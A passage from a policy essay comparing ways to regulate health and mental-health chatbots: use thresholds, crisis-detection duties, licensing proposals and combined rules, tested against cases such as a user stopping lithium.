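A law based on use would have to set its threshold as either a share of users or a number of people. If one in a thousand of an assistant's 500 million weekly users asks about stopping a psychiatric drug, that is a tiny share but half a million people. A threshold based on the number of people would exempt small companies, including one whose product gives terrible advice to every user. Search engines would exceed almost any threshold because millions of people look up their symptoms, so a law based on use alone would again make the comparison with books awkward.

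Outside pollsters can measure use roughly, but only the company can measure it well, by running software over people's conversations. This conflicts with the AMA's privacy goals. Henry reports that the association asked Congress for limits on collecting and keeping sensitive information and for a real ability to delete conversations. A company that followed this advice would have less data to count. It could classify conversations automatically, publish only totals and delete the text, but users would still have to trust it to do so. A company could also avoid the test by not measuring use, so lawmakers would need to require the count. Otherwise, the most careful companies would be regulated because of evidence they had collected themselves.

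Foreseeable use is better established in product liability law, where manufacturers are already expected to plan for misuse. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a children's advocacy group, would treat chatbots as products and hold companies responsible for the harm they cause, just as a manufacturer is responsible for a charger that starts a fire. The bill covers all chatbots and users of all ages, so a company could not avoid it by calling its chatbot a wellness product. But people could sue only after an injury.

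### Duties triggered by the conversation

Lawmakers can also require certain responses when a conversation shows signs of danger, without changing the product's classification. The AMA wants all chatbots to identify suicidal thoughts reliably and refer users to a hotline or further medical care. New York's law on companion chatbots already has a similar rule, and Idaho's will take effect in 2027. Delegates at the MHRA workshop suggested that products prompt users to seek professional advice after high-risk messages.

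A duty to respond to users in crisis has wide support. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 workshop of clinicians, developers, policymakers and patient advocates. The participants could not agree on what counts as an AI mental health tool, but they broadly agreed on measures including crisis response, transparency, data protection and parental controls. A crisis-response duty avoids the dispute over definitions because it applies to a stress app, a companion app and ChatGPT alike.

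Someone has to check whether the detection works. Stanford HAI's comment to FDA proposed a trusted outside evaluator, modeled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of facial recognition software that companies submit. The scholars knew of no public or nonprofit body that did this for mental health chatbots. They also wanted researchers to have access to the version that users see, because the programming interface that companies usually provide lacks the consumer product's memory and personality settings.

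Software that scores well on such a test can still raise many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves real suicidal intent, and the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would raise about 900 correct alerts and almost 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in twelve would be correct. That is tolerable if an alert adds a sentence about a crisis line to the reply, but not if it leads to a call to the police. The required response therefore has to be mild enough for the software's error rate.

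Companies could technically comply by adding a hotline number to every reply to a sad message, but users would soon ignore it. To discourage this, evaluators would have to score false alarms as well as missed crises. Companies could also train the model on the phrases evaluators use. The Stanford HAI workshop summary warns that the most dangerous conversations are hard to simulate and that single-session tests reveal little about long-term effects. Crisis detection can also be unreliable, as ChatGPT Health's inconsistent crisis banner shows.

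Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Associated Press that federal agencies could require companies to track and report users' suicidal thoughts (Fortune, 2025). This again raises privacy concerns, but annual totals would reveal much less about individuals than case reports and would still let a regulator spot a product whose alerts had stopped working.

The AMA's version would not help the woman on lithium, because she feels well and shows no sign of crisis. Legislators could extend the duty to a short list of dangerous decisions, such as stopping a psychiatric, epilepsy or heart drug. The assistant would have to explain the danger and urge her to talk to her prescriber. A longer list would push developers back toward refusing to discuss medicine.

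### Proof of competence

Several proposals would treat medical AI more like a doctor than a device. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that device rules suit narrow tools but not products with many skills. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes their comparison with human licensing. An AI system would pass tests of defined skills, which they call national board examinations, and then work under supervision in accredited centers, like a medical resident. A license would specify what the system may do, for which patients and with how much independence.

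Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more demanding version in JAMA in April 2026, mainly for AI that acts without human supervision. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Bergman gives the example of an AI working at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe, and it would hand serious cases to a human. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* covers a related plan by Patel and Blumenthal, which also includes supervised use and recertification.

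Britain may take a similar route within device law. In September 2026, a national commission set up by the device regulator recommended staged authorization, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the "L-plates" on learner drivers' cars. The government has not yet adopted the idea.

| Proposal | Entry requirement | Supervised stage | Who decides | Later checks |
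|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Tests of defined skills | Pilot in accredited centers | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for FDA and state medical boards | Tests repeated every year |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | At least the median human score on all three US medical licensing exams | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | A new office in the federal health department | Renewal every one or two years |
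| Cicero Institute | Application to the state, with insurance and bonding | Provisional license, normally for two years | State licensing agency | Audits and reports of harm |
| UK commission | Not yet specified | Close supervision with tight limits | MHRA | Continuous monitoring in use |

The American proposals differ most over who should be in charge. Bergman wants Congress to make federal certification binding on the states, and would discourage states from certifying competence themselves. The Cicero Institute wants each state to license clinical AI as a professional service, not a federally regulated device. A state can't exempt a product from federal device law by calling it a service, so a company might need both a state license and federal permission.

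The Cicero model is also the most favorable to companies. If the agency misses its deadline, usually 90 days after the application is complete, an applicant that swears it meets the minimum requirements automatically gets a 90-day provisional license. This protects start-ups from agency delays, but it also lets a company treat patients before the agency has finished its review. Licensees must save a copy of each version of their software for audits, except for parts they can't access, such as another company's language model. For a chatbot built on a foundation model, this exception could cover the part that writes the answers.

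Exams are a weak basis for any of these licenses. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, models working alone identified conditions far more often than people using them did. That gap would show up in the supervised stage, so this stage deserves more weight than the exam. Therapy is even harder to test. Stanford HAI commented that no current benchmark can certify a model as a therapist, because symptoms vary so much between people and treatment depends on context and judgment.

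Requiring insurance, a medical director and months of supervised work with patients would also favor large companies over small ones, and a company could avoid the process by calling its product informational. Under the Cicero model, even the lithium conversation might not need a license. The model law counts advice on "discontinuing treatment" as a clinical function, but it exempts advisory AI for chronic conditions, and a woman who has been stable for a year has a chronic condition. The law would put the conversation in the same category as advice about mild asthma.

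### Six tests applied to five cases

The table assumes a general-purpose assistant whose company makes no health claims. In the last column, a persona on the company's platform tells users it is a licensed therapist. The license row follows the Cicero model, the only one of these proposals with a full legal text.

| Test | Sleep coaching | Reading a lab result | Stopping lithium | Low mood that becomes suicidal | Persona calling itself a therapist |
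|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's claims | Not covered | Covered only if advertised | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the company is responsible for the claim |
| What the answer does | Not covered | Covered if it names a condition | Covered, even if the advice is good | Missed unless the reply diagnoses or treats | Covered once it diagnoses or treats |
| Directiveness and harm | Low | Depends on the result | High | Missed if the reply only informs | Depends on its advice |
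| Known use at scale | Not covered, since the use isn't medical | Covered on a large platform | Covered on a large platform | Covered on a large platform | Covered on a large platform |
| Triggered duties | None | None, unless the law lists dangerous results | Only if the law lists stopping medication | Crisis response required | None until the user shows signs of danger |
| License | Exempt | Usually exempt | Probably exempt | Possibly required | Penalties likely |

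Sleep coaching is the easy case, and it would not count as a medical product under any of the tests. A lab result is the hardest case to judge because the right level of oversight depends on the values. Explaining slightly low iron resembles a page in a health book, but dangerously high potassium needs urgent care, and the assistant has to recognize the difference before it can respond properly.

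The maker's claims matter most when a chatbot has a persona. In its comment, Stanford HAI gives Character.AI's "Trauma Therapist" and Meta's "My Therapist" as examples, and says users have sent hundreds of thousands of messages to personas like these. A false title misleads people even if the advice is sound, so a rule against it doesn't require anyone to judge the advice. Tennessee and Idaho already have rules of this kind. Unless the law also makes platforms responsible for descriptions their users write, at least once the company knows about them, this will be the easiest rule to evade.

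No single test works well for both the persona and the suicidal user. Aldhalimi (2026) similarly argues that none of the current state laws' approaches can serve as the model for future regulation, because AI for mental health support operates across several domains.

### Combinations that hold up

The most promising approach combines several tests with different purposes. A claims rule would ban false professional titles and unproven promises of treatment. Every chatbot available to the public would have to respond safely to signs of suicide risk and to a short list of dangerous medication decisions. Products that companies offer specifically for health would also undergo testing in proportion to their position on the grid. Large general-purpose assistants would undergo outside testing because people are known to use them for health, but they would not be classified as medical devices.

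Under these rules, the sleep advice would need no permission, and the lithium question would get a warning and a referral instead of a refusal. ChatGPT Health would face more testing than ordinary ChatGPT because OpenAI advertises that it explains lab results. In its comment, Stanford HAI also proposed requiring companies to designate a separate "therapy" version of their chatbots. That would give regulators a product with a clear purpose, although many users would probably keep using the ordinary version.

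The combination depends on several assumptions. Detection has to work in long, realistic conversations, and researchers have not yet convincingly shown that it does. An independent evaluator has to exist and have access to the products people actually use. The duties also need legislation, since FDA has no authority over chatbots that are not devices. And the rules only work where a company runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer can remove its safeguards, and no provider is there to notice a crisis.

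Small firms would bear some of the cost, because even a two-person start-up would need crisis detection. It could buy this from its foundation model supplier, so that thousands of apps share one tested system. Legislators could also reward firms that pass the outside tests. ALEC's *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, a draft from a conservative group that writes model state laws, offers developers with responsible practices a voluntary safe harbor instead of broader regulation. A safe harbor makes much more sense if companies have to earn it with test results than if they only have to file a policy.

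Combining the function test with a license requirement would better protect people from bad advice. But FDA has not authorized any generative AI device for mental health, so for now the combination would amount to a ban. The Stanford HAI workshop summary warns that bans aimed at therapy may push people toward general chatbots that are less suited to the task. If the ban also covered general chatbots, people without a therapist would lose the chatbot and get nothing in its place. The case for licensing will be stronger if supervised pilots produce systems that perform as well as clinicians, especially for narrow work such as adjusting insulin doses.

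The cheapest combination is the current claims test backed by lawsuits. Reason and Fairplay want very different things, but together their positions would produce roughly this result. It needs no new agency and leaves small developers free to experiment. But it relies on injured people to discover what went wrong and prove it. The woman who relapses months after stopping lithium may never connect her relapse to a conversation that began with a question about sleep.
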